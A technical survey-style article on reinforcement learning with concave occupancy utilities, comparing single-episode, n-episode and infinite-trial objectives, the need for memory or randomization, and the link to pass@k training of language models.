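| 1 | 0.031 | 0.173 | 0.223 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.076 | 0.118 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.0003 | 0.0013 | 0.0025 |

These figures apply to pooled episodes. If the designer scores each run separately, the coin-tosser still loses 0.173 per run on average, however many runs there are.

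Mutti and colleagues also conclude that π† converges to π* as n grows. The policies' values do converge, but the policies themselves may not. In the three-room example, seeking the unseen room is optimal for every n. The coin-tosser also maximizes J_inf, but it is not optimal under J_n for any finite n. As n grows, its loss shrinks toward zero, but its behavior stays just as different from the best policy's.

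### Longer episodes

Lengthening an episode can have the same effect as pooling more episodes. If the three-room agent returns to the center after every visit and tosses a fair coin to choose the next side room, an episode of T steps contains T/2 independent choices, and the gap is about 1/(2nT). One episode of 400 steps has the same gap as a hundred pooled episodes of four steps.

Behind the two doors, extra length changes nothing, because every later step repeats the result of the one random choice.

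In both of their papers, Mutti and colleagues remark that the difference between finite and infinite trials "fades away" in the infinite-horizon setting of earlier work. Santos and colleagues disagree, and show that whether it fades depends on how the designer measures occupancy over an endless run and on whether the agent can become stuck.

With discounting, a visit at step t counts (1−γ)γ^t toward the state's share. Most of the weight falls on roughly the first 1/(1−γ) steps, so running the episode longer doesn't average out randomness in the early steps. Santos and colleagues prove that the gap can persist, using an example with two absorbing states. If the utility is −Σ d(s)², an agent that enters the first state with probability p has a one-episode gap of 2p(1−p)γ².

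Being stuck is not necessary for a discounted gap. The agent that keeps tossing coins in the three rooms has one too, although it is much smaller. Under the same utility, its gap for one episode is

(1−γ)γ² / (2(1+γ)(1+γ²))

which is close to (1−γ)/8 when γ is near 1. The two cases separate as the discount weakens:

| Measure of occupancy | Three rooms, new coin toss each time | Two doors, one coin toss |
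|---|---|---|
| Discounted, γ = 0.9 | 0.012 | 0.405 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.99 | 0.0012 | 0.490 |
| Long-run average | 0 | 0.500 |

A designer can compute the lower bound for discounted problems without simulation. Santos and colleagues rewrite each variance as (1−γ)² times the variance of a discounted return, where the agent receives a reward of 1 each time it takes a given action in a given state. Formulas for the variance of such returns have existed since the 1980s.

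**Long-run averages in unichain processes.** An endless run can also be measured by the limiting share of time the agent spends in each state. The result depends on recurrent classes. Under a fixed stationary policy, a recurrent class is a set of states that the agent never leaves after entering, and it keeps returning to every state in the set. A process is unichain if every deterministic stationary policy produces just one recurrent class, possibly along with some states that the agent eventually leaves for good. Otherwise it is multichain.

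Santos and colleagues prove that in a unichain process, J_n equals J_inf for every stationary policy and every n if F is continuous and bounded. The gap is zero because, by the ergodic theorem for Markov chains, the agent's occupancy converges with probability 1 to the same limit in every run.

Their theorem and the inequality at the start of this section together imply that, in a unichain process, some stationary policy achieves the best possible J_inf with zero gap. No other policy, even one with memory, can therefore do better in a single run. A designer with a long-run average goal in such a process can plan with J_inf.

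The restriction to stationary policies is important. In a two-room example, the agent names the room it wants at each step, reaches it with probability 0.9, and otherwise lands in the other one. This process is unichain. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step divides its time evenly in every run and has an entropy gap of zero. An agent that tosses the coin once and then names the same room forever spends nine tenths of its time in that room. Its expected occupancy is also even, but each run has entropy 0.325, which leaves a gap of 0.368. This is a mixture policy of the kind that Roijers and colleagues considered inappropriate for medical treatment, and the long horizon does not remove the gap.

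**Long-run averages in multichain processes.** If chance decides which recurrent class the agent ends up in, the gap can survive an infinite horizon. Let α_l be the probability of ending in class l, μ_l(s) the share of time the agent then spends in state s, and π(a|s) the probability of taking action a there. For a utility with curvature of at least c, Santos and colleagues prove that

J_inf − J_n ≥ (c/(2n)) Σ_l α_l(1−α_l) Σ_{s,a} π(a|s)² μ_l(s)²

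where the inner sum covers the states of class l and their actions. The factor α_l(1−α_l) is the variance of a yes-or-no event, namely whether the agent ends up in that class. It is zero if the outcome is certain and largest at even odds.

Each of the two doors leads to a recurrent class with one state and one action, so μ_l(s) and π(a|s) equal 1. If an agent picks door A with probability p, the double sum is p(1−p) + (1−p)p = 2p(1−p). For −Σ d(s)², where c = 2, the bound is 2p(1−p)/n. With p = 1/2 and one episode, the bound is 1/2, which equals the exact gap. For entropy, where c = 1, the bound with the same p and n is 1/4, while the true gap is 0.693.

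The two objectives can agree even in a multichain process. If the agent always takes door A, for example, it ends up in the same place every time. Santos and colleagues also describe an imitation problem where a policy creates two recurrent classes, but the agent can't reach one of them from its starting state. In that problem, the two objectives agree for every stationary policy.

Even a multichain process can avoid a loss if the agent can get from any state to any other. When a policy would leave the agent stuck, a designer can modify it to switch with a small probability. The agent then has a single recurrent class, and its long-run occupancy can be as close as desired to the one that maximizes J_inf. Mannor and Tsitsiklis's agent, which should divide its time evenly but rarely switch, is an example. The loss under long-run averages persists only when some choice is irreversible.

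Infinite-horizon results can be a poor guide to long but finite episodes. Suppose an agent behind one of the two doors slips through to the other side with probability 0.001 at each step. The process is now unichain, so the long-run gap is zero. But in an episode of 100 steps the agent usually doesn't slip, and under −Σ d(s)² the gap is still about 0.47, compared with 0.50 without slipping. It falls to about 0.005 only when the episode lasts 100,000 steps. The gap depends on how long the episode is relative to the time the agent takes to move between regions.

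### What the experiments found

Mutti and colleagues measured the single-episode loss on three deliberately tiny processes. For each process, they used dynamic programming over complete histories to compute a policy that maximizes the single-trial objective, and compared it with a randomized stationary policy from an infinite-trials optimization. They ran each policy 1,000 times and scored every episode separately.

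In the exploration test, the utility was entropy and episodes lasted six steps. The single-trial policy spent equal time in all three states in every episode, which gives the maximum entropy of ln 3, or 1.099. The infinite-trials policy randomized its actions in all three states, and in some episodes it divided its time unevenly among them.

In the imitation test, episodes lasted 12 steps, and the expert spent one third of the time in one state and two thirds in the other. The agent had to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expert's occupancy. The single-trial policy matched this occupancy exactly each time, while the infinite-trials policy sometimes did not.

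The third test used conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average over the worst 40% of outcomes. (Whether CVaR is a function of occupancy is a separate question.) In each five-step episode, the agent could stay in a risky state with a reward of 10 or move to a safer one with a reward of 1, and it could also land by chance in a state with no reward. The single-trial policy adjusted to what had happened so far in the episode and did significantly better than the infinite-trials policy.

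These tests show that a policy from a standard infinite-trials method can do worse in a single episode, but they don't isolate the cause. The optimization required only that the flow into each state equal the flow out of it, with no starting state or horizon, so it found the best policy for an endless run. Some of the shortfall in a six-step episode may come from that mismatch. In the exploration and imitation tests, the single-trial policies matched the target in every episode, so their expected occupancies matched it too. These policies therefore also maximize J_inf, and a different J_inf solver could have returned them.

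Santos and colleagues studied the gap by evaluating fixed policies instead of optimizing. They used an exploration process and an imitation process, both adapted from Mutti and colleagues, and the process with a start state, two absorbing states and a quadratic cost. They varied the number of pooled episodes, the episode length and the discount factor, and ran each setting with 100 random seeds.

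With discounting, the finite-trials score approached J_inf only when the episodes were both numerous and long. Length matters partly because cutting off a discounted run early changes its expected occupancy. This effect is unrelated to Jensen's inequality, and pooling more episodes can't correct it. When Santos and colleagues let the episodes run forever, the discounted gap remained large with few episodes. As the discount factor approached 1, the gap vanished in the exploration and imitation processes, where the chosen policies had one recurrent class, but not in the process with two absorbing states.

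Adding a small probability of moving from any state to any other made all three processes unichain. The long-run gap then disappeared in all three, while the discounted gap persisted. These results agree with the theorems but don't indicate how large the gap usually is in practice, because the processes were built to illustrate the theorems.

The later paper by Santos and colleagues on online planning better shows the loss in somewhat larger problems. It compares a random policy, a policy that maximizes the discounted J_inf, and a planner that searches ahead at each step while tracking the occupancy so far. The larger environments are the standard tests FrozenLake (crossing a grid of ice), Taxi (transporting a passenger), and mountain car (getting an underpowered car up a hill). The discount factor was 0.9, and each policy had ten runs. The table gives the average single-episode cost, so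 lower is better.

| Task | Random | Best for J_inf | Single-trial planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration, small process | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Exploration, FrozenLake | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Exploration, Taxi | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Exploration, mountain car | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Imitation, small process | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Imitation, FrozenLake | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Imitation, Taxi | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
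| Imitation, mountain car | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Largest of three costs, small process | 1.23 | 1.17 | 1.07 |

The planner did better in eight of the nine tasks and tied in the other. For exploration in the three larger environments, the best policy for J_inf scored closer to the random policy than to the planner. For imitation in Taxi and mountain car, the same policy achieved all or most of the planner's improvement over random. Unlike the 2023 tests, this comparison uses the same discounted occupancy for both objectives, and the episodes of 100 or 200 steps were long enough for the cutoff to have almost no effect. The planner only approximates the best single-trial policy, so apart from sampling error in the ten runs, the true losses are at least as large as these differences.

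## Why can the best policy for one episode need memory?

In the three-room example, the best agent under J_1 goes to the side room it has not yet seen, so it has to remember which side room it visited first. Under J_inf, an agent without memory that chooses between the side rooms by coin toss does just as well. More generally, memory can improve the best achievable J_1 but never the best achievable J_inf.

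### Averages never need memory

Take any policy, however much it remembers, and work out how often it takes each action in each state at each time step, averaged over all the episodes it could produce. Then build a Markovian copy that chooses its actions with the same frequencies:

π'_t(a|s) = P(s_t = s, a_t = a) / P(s_t = s)

The probabilities on the right are those of the original policy. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, use this textbook construction to show that the copy has the same expected occupancy as the original. The proof is by induction on the time step. Both policies start from the same distribution over states. Suppose they are in each state with the same probability at step t. Then they also take each action in each state with the same probability, because the copy uses the original's frequencies.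 The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the two policies are again in each state with the same probability at step t + 1. Expected occupancy is the average of these probabilities over the time steps, so both policies have the same expected occupancy and the same J_inf.

When the agent that seeks the unseen room stands in the center for the second time, it goes left in half of all episodes and right in the other half. Its copy therefore goes left or right with equal probability, whichever side room it visited first. The copy is in each room at each step as often as the original, so J_inf stays at 1.040. But in half of all episodes it returns to the side room it has already visited, so J_1 drops to 0.866.

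A memoryless policy that copies the expected occupancy of a policy with memory may have to randomize where the original did not, and in a finite episode it may need to know the time step. With discounting over an infinite horizon, it does not need the time step. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove that a stationary policy can match the discounted occupancy of any policy that starts each episode with a blank memory. In each state, the stationary policy takes each action with probability equal to its share of the original policy's discounted visits to that state.

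Their example has one state and two actions, one that continues the episode and one that ends it. Suppose the original agent continues twice and then stops, and let γ = 0.9. The discounted count is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 for continuing and 0.81 for stopping. The stationary copy continues with probability 1.9/2.71, or about 0.70, at every step. Its expected discounted counts are also 1.9 and 0.81. But the original's episodes always last three steps, while the copy's can last any number of steps.

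Laroche and colleagues knew of no earlier formal proof, even for finite problems, but *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) cites several, including one from 1997 that covers very general infinite state spaces. Laroche and colleagues also treat problems without discounting, where a matching Markovian policy may not exist if the expected number of visits is infinite.

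### A clock and a history

The same copying argument fails for J_1, because J_1 depends on which visits occur in the same episode. In the three rooms, suppose a Markovian agent goes left on its last move with probability q. Chance picked the first side room with a fair coin, and the agent's last move doesn't depend on that pick. The agent therefore repeats the first room with probability

q × 1/2 + (1 − q) × 1/2 = 1/2

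whatever q is. Every Markovian policy scores 0.866, including those that don't randomize at all. All of these policies may use the time step, but knowing that it is time for the last move doesn't tell the agent which room came first.

If the agent chooses the first side room itself, it doesn't need memory. It can go left on its first move and right on its last, using only a clock, and score 1.040 every time. More generally, a clock is enough whenever the starting state is fixed and the transitions are deterministic. J_1 averages the utilities of complete episodes, so no policy can beat the best single sequence of actions. The agent can carry out that sequence by looking up the action for each time step.

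A clock alone can improve an agent's score. Suppose an agent starts in room X and can move once, irreversibly, to room Y. The episode has four steps, and the utility is the entropy of the agent's occupancy. With a clock, the agent spends two steps in each room and scores 0.693. A stationary agent has to use the same probability of leaving at every step. Its best choice is 0.79, which gives an average score of 0.579.

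Some of the evidence for memory in the 2022 paper on entropy shows only that the policy needs to know the time step. In the paper's opening illustration, the agent is between two rooms and has just enough steps to visit every state in both. Mutti and colleagues write that the best Markovian strategy randomizes in the middle, so the agent may explore the same room twice. But their definition lets a Markovian policy depend on the time step, so it can go left the first time and right the second.

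The experiments in that paper compare history-dependent policies with stationary ones. In a small version of the two-room problem, with three states and nine steps, the history-dependent policy followed the best trajectory in every run. The stationary policy chose at random in the middle state and often did worse. A policy that used only the current state and the time step could also have followed the best trajectory.

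Their second environment, River Swim, is a better test of memory because chance affects whether the agent makes progress. It has three states, and episodes last ten steps. Both policies reached the far state equally well, but only the history-dependent one then balanced its time among the earlier states. Mutti and colleagues note that policies with a clock give similar results in stochastic environments, but they report numbers only for the stationary policy, so the size of the gain from memory alone is unknown.

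### With memory, chance is unnecessary

For a single episode, some deterministic history-dependent policy is always optimal. To prove this, Mutti and colleagues turn the problem into an ordinary one with a reward:

1. Treat each possible history as a state of its own. In the three rooms, "center, left, center" and "center, right, center" become two different states.
2. Keep the actions and the transition probabilities. Taking an action extends the history by one step.
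3. Pay no reward until the end, and then pay F(d_1), the utility of the completed episode.

The expected total reward in the enlarged problem equals J_1. A finite-horizon problem with an ordinary reward always has an optimal policy that is Markovian and deterministic. Each state in the enlarged problem is a whole history from the original problem, so a Markovian policy in the enlarged problem is a history-dependent policy in the original.

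The same construction shows how to find the policy by working backward. At the last decision, the history is known, so the agent can compute the expected utility of each action and take the best. After "center, left, center", going right gives 1.040 and going left gives 0.693. The agent can then solve the second-to-last decisions in the same way, and so on back to the start. Randomizing at any decision only averages the values of the available actions, so it can't beat the best of them.

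This argument doesn't use concavity. It works for any utility of a finished episode, including the convex and mixed utilities that are common under ESR. It fails for J_inf because the utility of an average isn't an average of rewards paid at the end of each episode. The two objectives therefore make opposite demands: J_inf may require randomization but never memory, and J_1 may require memory but never randomization. (Randomization can become useful again when several independent episodes count together.)

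### What a Markovian policy loses

Mutti and colleagues also bound the loss of the best Markovian policy. They compare its actions with those of the optimal history-dependent policy up to the first point where the two differ. If the actions never differ, the Markovian agent loses nothing, so its loss is the probability of a deviation times the average loss when one occurs. For the loss from each deviation, the lower bound uses the gap between the best policy and the runner-up, and the upper bound uses the gap between the best and the worst.

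In the three rooms, the Markovian agent deviates with probability 1/2. The best policy scores 1.040 and the worst 0.693, so the upper bound is 0.173, which equals the true loss. The lower bound is 0.087 if the second-best policy must be deterministic, since that policy scores 0.866. If randomized policies are allowed, the second-best score can be arbitrarily close to the best, so the lower bound falls to zero.

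The upper bound can be too small when luck early in the episode determines how much the agent's later actions can affect the score. Suppose half of all episodes start in a sealed room, where the agent can do nothing and scores 0. This halves the gap between the best and worst policies to 0.173 and the probability of a deviation to 1/4. The bound becomes 0.043, but the true loss is 0.087. The bound is too small because it measures the loss from a deviation against the worst average over all episodes, but deviations happen only in episodes that start outside the room. The 2022 paper avoids this problem by using the worst way the current episode could still end.

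Mutti and colleagues conclude that wherever the best action depends on the history, the best Markovian policy must randomize, and that this randomization causes the loss. The three rooms are a counterexample, because always going left on the last move scores 0.866, the same as tossing a coin.

A Markovian policy with a clock never needs to randomize under J_1. An episode passes through a given state at a given time step at most once. If the policy's behavior everywhere else is fixed, J_1 is therefore a weighted average of the values the policy would have with each action there, and switching to the best action can't lower it. Repeating this for every state and time step produces a deterministic Markovian policy that is at least as good. The argument doesn't apply to a stationary policy, which may face the same choice several times in an episode, and the stationary agent in rooms X and Y does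 need to randomize.

A Markovian agent can fall short of the optimum because it must treat different histories alike. It falls short exactly when every optimal deterministic policy sometimes takes different actions in the same state at the same time step, depending on what happened earlier. This is true whether or not the agent randomizes.

### The ranking with discounting

In their paper on online planning, Santos and colleagues extend the comparison to endless discounted episodes. They prove that in one problem, for every discount factor between 0 and 1, some Markovian policy does better than every stationary policy, and some history-dependent policy does better than every Markovian one.

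The problem resembles the three rooms. The agent starts in L or R with equal probability, then alternates forever between returning to the center and choosing L or R. The objective to minimize is the sum of the squared discounted shares of time in L and R. These two shares always add up to 1/(1 + γ), so the objective is lowest when they are equal.

Santos and colleagues check the inequalities with computer algebra, but the advantage of memory also has a short proof. Write the cost in terms of the imbalance, the share of L minus the share of R:

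cost = (1/(1 + γ)² + imbalance²) / 2

The starting room contributes 1 − γ to the imbalance if it is L and −(1 − γ) if it is R. Let D be the contribution of all later visits. Under a Markovian policy, D has the same distribution after either start, because the agent is always in the center one step later and doesn't know where it came from. The average squared imbalance is then

E[D²] + (1 − γ)²

so it is at least (1 − γ)². An agent that remembers its starting room can visit the other one next and keep alternating. Its imbalance is (1 − γ)/(1 + γ²) in size, which is always smaller than 1 − γ.

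For γ = 0.9, the costs are:

| Policy | What it uses | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a fair coin at every return (best stationary policy) | current state | 0.1530 |
| Go to R, then L, then R, and so on | state and clock | 0.1445 |
| Best fixed schedule (best Markovian policy) | state and clock | 0.1435 |
| Alternate, beginning with the room it did not start in | history | 0.1400 |
| Best history-dependent policy | history | 0.1385 |

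The second and fourth rows show the policies that Santos and colleagues use in their proof. The best fixed schedule makes D exactly zero, which is possible at γ = 0.9 because the discounted weights of the later visits shrink slowly enough for the agent to split them into two equal parts. The best history-dependent policy chooses the later visits so that they exactly cancel the effect of the start. In this problem, the clock accounts for about two thirds of the improvement from the best stationary policy to the best overall, and memory accounts for the rest.

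### Visit counts are enough

Under J_1 without discounting, the utility depends on how often the agent visited each state, not on the order of the visits. The agent therefore needs to keep only its current state and its visit counts so far, rather than its complete history.

To prove this, let N(s) be the number of visits to state s up to now, including the current step. The final occupancy is

d_1(s) = (N(s) + future visits to s) / T

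If two histories have the same current state and the same counts, they also have the same number of steps left, because the counts add up to the number of steps taken. Future transitions depend only on the current state and later actions. Any plan for the rest of the episode therefore leads to the same distribution of final occupancies after either history, so a plan that is best after one is also best after the other.

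The value of the best plan can be computed from the counts alone. When the counts add up to T, it is V(s, N) = F(N/T). Before that,

V(s, N) = max_a Σ_s' P(s'|s, a) V(s', N + e_s')

where e_s' adds one visit to state s'. The agent takes an action that achieves the maximum. This policy is deterministic, and no policy with a longer memory can do better. If the utility depends on actions as well as states, the agent counts state-action pairs instead.

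With three states and four steps, there are 3⁴ = 81 sequences of states but only 15 count vectors. With ten steps, there are 59,049 sequences and 66 count vectors. In general, S states and T steps allow S^T sequences, while the number of count vectors is the binomial coefficient C(T + S − 1, S − 1). During the episode the agent also needs its current state, which multiplies the number of cases by at most S. For a fixed number of states, the number of cases grows only polynomially with episode length, but it is still far too large for a building with a thousand cells.

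Some problems need even less memory. In the three rooms, the agent only has to remember one bit, whether the first side room was L or R. Mutti and colleagues (2022) suggest a sliding window that keeps only the most recent states. A window of two is enough for their three-state version of the two-room problem, because in the middle the agent only needs to know which side it came from. They write that in River Swim, any window shorter than the episode causes some loss.

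They also propose a running trace, with one number for each state. At every step, the agent multiplies all the numbers by a factor λ between 0 and 1, then adds 1 to the current state's number. If λ were 1, the trace would equal the visit counts and lose nothing that matters. A smaller λ gives old visits less weight, whereas an undiscounted occupancy weights all visits equally.

### Accrued reward is enough for ESR

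In multi-objective problems the utility depends on the return vector, so it is natural for the agent to remember the accrued reward, the vector of rewards collected so far. The final return is the accrued reward plus whatever the agent collects from now on. By the same argument as for counts, the current state, the accrued reward and the time step are sufficient. The agent needs the time step separately because it can't work out how many steps have passed from the accrued reward, as it could from visit counts. Kim and colleagues use these three as the state of their enlarged problem.

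In their three-action example, where the actions pay (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9), the balanced action is best if the agent arrives with nothing, but the third is best if it arrives with (2, 0). Kim and colleagues present this as a demonstration that the best ESR policy is not Markovian, although each version of the problem has an optimal Markovian policy of its own. A small change completes the argument: let chance decide whether the first reward is (0, 0) or (2, 0), with equal probability, and let both outcomes lead to the same state. The expected utilities are then:

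| Policy | After (0, 0) | After (2, 0) | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | log 9 | log 11 | 2.298 |
| Always the balanced action | log 16 | log 24 | 2.975 |
| Always the third action | log 9 | log 27 | 2.747 |
| Balanced after (0, 0), third after (2, 0) | log 16 | log 27 | 3.034 |

Only an agent that remembers its first reward can follow the last policy. Randomizing among the three actions without remembering the reward can't score above 2.975, because the result is an average of the scores in the first three rows.

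Histories with different visit counts can have the same accrued reward. Accrued reward can also reflect chance outcomes that the counts omit, such as the catch in the fishing problem of Roijers and colleagues. If the utility is linear, the agent can ignore accrued reward, because what it has already collected doesn't change the value of collecting more.

### Discounted occupancy as memory

With discounting, the visit counts become a running occupancy, in which a visit at step t adds γ^t to the entry for that state-action pair. Santos and colleagues use it, together with the current state, as the agent's memory. The agent doesn't need a separate clock, because after l steps the entries add up to (1 − γ^l)/(1 − γ), which is different for every l.

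Santos and colleagues also claim that the running occupancy and the current state determine the complete history, so that histories and memory states match one to one. This is true for some discount factors but not for all. Let γ be about 0.618, the number for which γ + γ² = 1. Consider an agent with a single action in each state, and compare two histories that lead to the same current state:

- A, B, B gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of γ + γ² = 1.
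- B, A, A gives B a weight of 1 and A a weight of γ + γ² = 1.

The running occupancies are equal although the histories differ. The proof by Santos and colleagues goes wrong where it uses the linear independence of exponential functions. Linear independence means that a combination of different exponentials is zero at every point only if all its coefficients are zero. The proof applies this to a combination that is zero at one point, which can happen even when some coefficients are not zero.

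The claim does hold for every rational discount factor between 0 and 1, including the 0.9 used in the experiments. If two different histories had the same running occupancy, γ would be a root of a polynomial whose coefficients are all −1, 0 or 1. By the rational root theorem, the only nonzero rational roots of such a polynomial are 1 and −1.

The failure at special discount factors does not harm the method. If two histories have the same running occupancy and lead to the same state, they also have the same number of steps. Any plan for the remaining steps then produces the same distribution of final occupancies after either history, so the agent can safely treat them alike.

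A one-to-one match is a disadvantage for a planner because tracking the running occupancy then involves as many cases as tracking the full sequence of states. With three states, four steps and γ = 0.9, all 81 sequences of states give different discounted occupancies, whereas without discounting they give only 15 count vectors. Santos and colleagues write that it is unclear whether their results carry over to the undiscounted setting. The one-to-one match doesn't carry over, since the order of visits no longer affects the counts, but the argument from visit counts shows that the running occupancy is still enough for an optimal policy.

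## What changes when several episodes are judged together?

An agent with memory never needs to randomize when its utility depends on a single episode, but it may need to when several episodes are judged together, depending on what it knows about the other episodes while it acts. The n-trial objective J_n suits goals that depend on several episodes. For example, several robots might map one building and combine their maps, so that only their joint coverage matters.

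In their 2023 paper, Mutti and colleagues study three ways of collecting the n episodes:

- One agent runs them in sequence and remembers the earlier ones.
- Several workers run them in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and a central controller sees every worker's state.
- Several workers run them in parallel without communicating, and all follow the same policy.

In the two-door example with two episodes and entropy as the utility, a single agent can take door A first and door B second, or a controller can send two workers through different doors in parallel. Either way, the pooled record contains each door once and scores ln 2, or 0.693. If the workers can't communicate and follow the same deterministic policy, they go through the same door and score 0. If they can't communicate but each tosses a fair coin, they average 0.347, the same as the coin-tosser over two episodes.

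No arrangement can exceed the best J_inf, which is also ln 2 here. Under any arrangement, the expected pooled occupancy is one that some single policy could achieve, so Jensen's inequality still applies.

### One long episode or one joint episode

Mutti and colleagues reduce the sequential case to a single episode by joining n episodes of T steps into one of nT steps. After every T steps, the new process draws a new starting state, regardless of the agent's actions. The pooled occupancy of the short episodes equals the occupancy of the long one, so J_n in the original process equals J_1 in the new one. Some deterministic policy with memory is therefore optimal. As in a single episode, the agent can base its choices on its current state and visit counts, but the counts now cover all the episodes so far.

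When parallel workers communicate, their n current states can be treated as one joint state and their n actions as one joint action. J_n is then again the J_1 of a single process, so a deterministic controller with memory is optimal. Mutti and colleagues apply the utility F to the joint process unchanged, which needs a small correction because F takes shares of time in the original states, while the joint process gives shares of time in combinations of states. Averaging over the workers converts the joint shares into the shares F needs, and because averaging is linear, the utility stays concave in the joint shares.

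The joint process has many more states than the long process, which joins the episodes end to end. If a building has a thousand cells, two robots have a million joint states and three have a billion. The long process has at most n times as many states as a single episode.

Running episodes in sequence can also give a different result from running them in parallel with communication. Suppose an agent has a 0.9 probability of ending up behind the door it chooses, and otherwise ends up behind the other door. The pooled record is even if one episode ends behind each door. In sequence, the agent sees where the first episode ended and aims for the other door, so the record is even with probability 0.9. Two parallel workers must choose at the same moment, so they aim for different doors. The record is then even only if both succeed or both fail, which happens with probability 0.82. Parallel workers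 can have the advantage when chance acts before the choice, because each worker can then take the others' luck into account.

### Identical copies that cannot communicate

The joint-episode argument relies on a controller that sees all the workers and can give them different actions. Identical copies without communication have no such controller. If each copy picks door A with probability p, then

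J_2 = 2p(1 − p) ln 2

This is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and highest when p = 1/2, so the best shared policy must randomize. J_1 is linear in the probabilities at any one decision, so a single episode never requires randomizing. With identical copies, the same probability enters the objective once for each copy, so the objective can be highest at a probability between 0 and 1.

If the two workers may follow different policies, choosing A with probabilities p and q, the formula becomes

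J_2 = [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] ln 2

This is linear in each of p and q when the other is fixed. The best choice is p = 1 and q = 0, or the reverse, so neither worker randomizes. The same reasoning works for any environment and any number of workers, because if all policies but one are fixed, the remaining worker faces a single-episode problem, which has a deterministic solution. So even workers that cannot communicate don't need to randomize if the designer can give them different policies in advance.

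| Arrangement, two episodes | Doors always work | Doors work 9 times in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| In sequence, second episode aims for the door not yet used | 0.693 | 0.624 |
| In parallel, one worker assigned to each door | 0.693 | 0.568 |
| Identical copies, fair coin | 0.347 | 0.347 |
| Identical copies, always A | 0 | 0.125 |

Mutti and colleagues use a larger example to prove that the third case does not reduce to a single episode. Their example has seven states, deterministic transitions, a fixed start and a horizon of seven steps, and in two of the states the agent can go up or down. They state that for entropy and every n above 1, the best shared policy randomizes between up and down. No single-episode problem can be equivalent, because none requires randomizing. The same result can be proved with the two-door example, which has only one decision.

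With deterministic transitions and a fixed start, a deterministic policy produces the same record every time, so pooling copies of that record changes nothing and the best deterministic policy is the same for every n. (The paper's lemma omits the fixed-start condition.) Mutti and colleagues bound the loss from using only deterministic policies at the order of LT√S, where L is the Lipschitz constant of F. The factor T is unnecessary here too, because the loss is at most the one-episode Jensen gap of the best randomized policy, which is at most L√S. Unlike the loss from planning with J_inf, this loss need not shrink as n grows. In the two-door example it rises from 0.347 at n = 2 toward 0.693, because identical deterministic copies always score 0.

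### When the environment supplies the randomness

The second counterexample shows that with stochastic transitions, even the best deterministic policy can depend on n. The agent passes through two states and then goes up or down. Going up leads to one end state, while going down leads to either of two others with equal probability, apart from a small chance of failure.

Going down can fail, leaving the agent in a state it has already visited. Without failure, every episode visits three different states and scores ln 3, or 1.099, whether the agent goes up or down. Any chance of failure therefore makes going up better for a single episode. When two episodes are pooled, always going up still scores 1.099. If the agent always goes down, the two episodes end in different states half the time, and the average score is 1.214. Going down remains better if the chance of failure is small enough, so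 the best deterministic policy switches from up to down.

Mutti and colleagues compare only deterministic policies in this example. A shared policy that goes up a third of the time does better, scoring 1.253, because it makes all three end states equally likely. Two workers with different policies, one going up and the other down, always reach different end states and score 1.330.

### Training different workers to specialize

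De Paola, Zamboni and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diversity in Parallel Agents*, train parallel workers with different policies to maximize the entropy of their pooled record. They split the entropy of the workers' average occupancy into two parts:

pooled entropy = average entropy of each worker + average divergence of each worker from the pool

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With one worker assigned to each door, the first part is 0 and the second is ln 2. In general, the second part is ln m when m workers keep to separate regions and 0 when their expected occupancies are identical.

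De Paola and colleagues tested this in two 43-state grid worlds, a maze and a pair of rooms joined by a corridor, both with and without random transitions. They compared teams of specialized workers with a single policy trained on the same number of pooled episodes. The teams had higher pooled entropy and visited more distinct states in all four environments. Their behavior was also nearly deterministic, as expected from workers with different policies. However, every policy used only the current state, so the results don't show how much a single policy could gain from a clock or memory.

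### Language models and the best of k samples

A language model that solves math problems or writes programs can often make several attempts, with an automatic checker to pick out a correct one. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. In *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, Walder and Karkhanis (2025) train models to maximize pass@k directly.

Pass@k can be read as an n-trial objective for identical copies that don't communicate. Treat each attempt as an episode that ends in one of two states, correct or incorrect, and let x be the share of the k attempts that end in the correct state. Use the utility

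F(x) = min(1, kx)

F is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 if none did. It is concave because it is the smaller of two linear functions. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

J_1 = p

J_k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

J_inf = min(1, kp)

J_1 is pass@1 and J_k is pass@k. With p = 0.2 and k = 5, the three values are 0.2, 0.672 and 1. This reading is an interpretation, not a result from the pass@k papers, which define the measure directly as a probability of success.

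For a single problem with a known answer, pass@1 and pass@k both favor giving the correct answer every time. Randomization helps when the model doesn't know which answer is correct. Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, give an example with two actions, of which exactly one pays off. The first is the right one with probability 0.75. For one attempt, the agent should always take the first action. For two independent attempts that each take it with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

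0.75(1 − (1 − p)²) + 0.25(1 − p²)

The probability that at least one of the two attempts succeeds is highest when each takes the first action with probability p = 0.75. It is then 0.8125, compared with 0.75 for always taking the first action, but a single attempt's chance of success falls from 0.75 to 0.625. If the two attempts could coordinate, they would take different actions, and at least one would always succeed.

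*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) explains how the same trade-off arises across many problems. On any one problem, the gradient of pass@k, the direction in which training changes the model, is the gradient of pass@1 multiplied by k(1 − p)^(k−1), so the two never conflict. But the multiplier is larger for problems that the model rarely solves. For k = 8, it is about 5.6 when the model succeeds 5% of the time and about 0.06 when it succeeds half the time. Because all problems share the same parameters, changes that help with the hard problems can make the model worse at others, so average pass@1 can fall while pass@k rises.

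In Walder and Karkhanis's experiments with Gemma2-9B, a small open model from Google, training for pass@8 instead of pass@1 raised pass@8 on the MATH benchmark from 37.1% to 42.6% and lowered pass@1 from 22.2% to 20.7%. The standard errors are between 0.5 and 0.7 points, so the gain is clearer than the loss.

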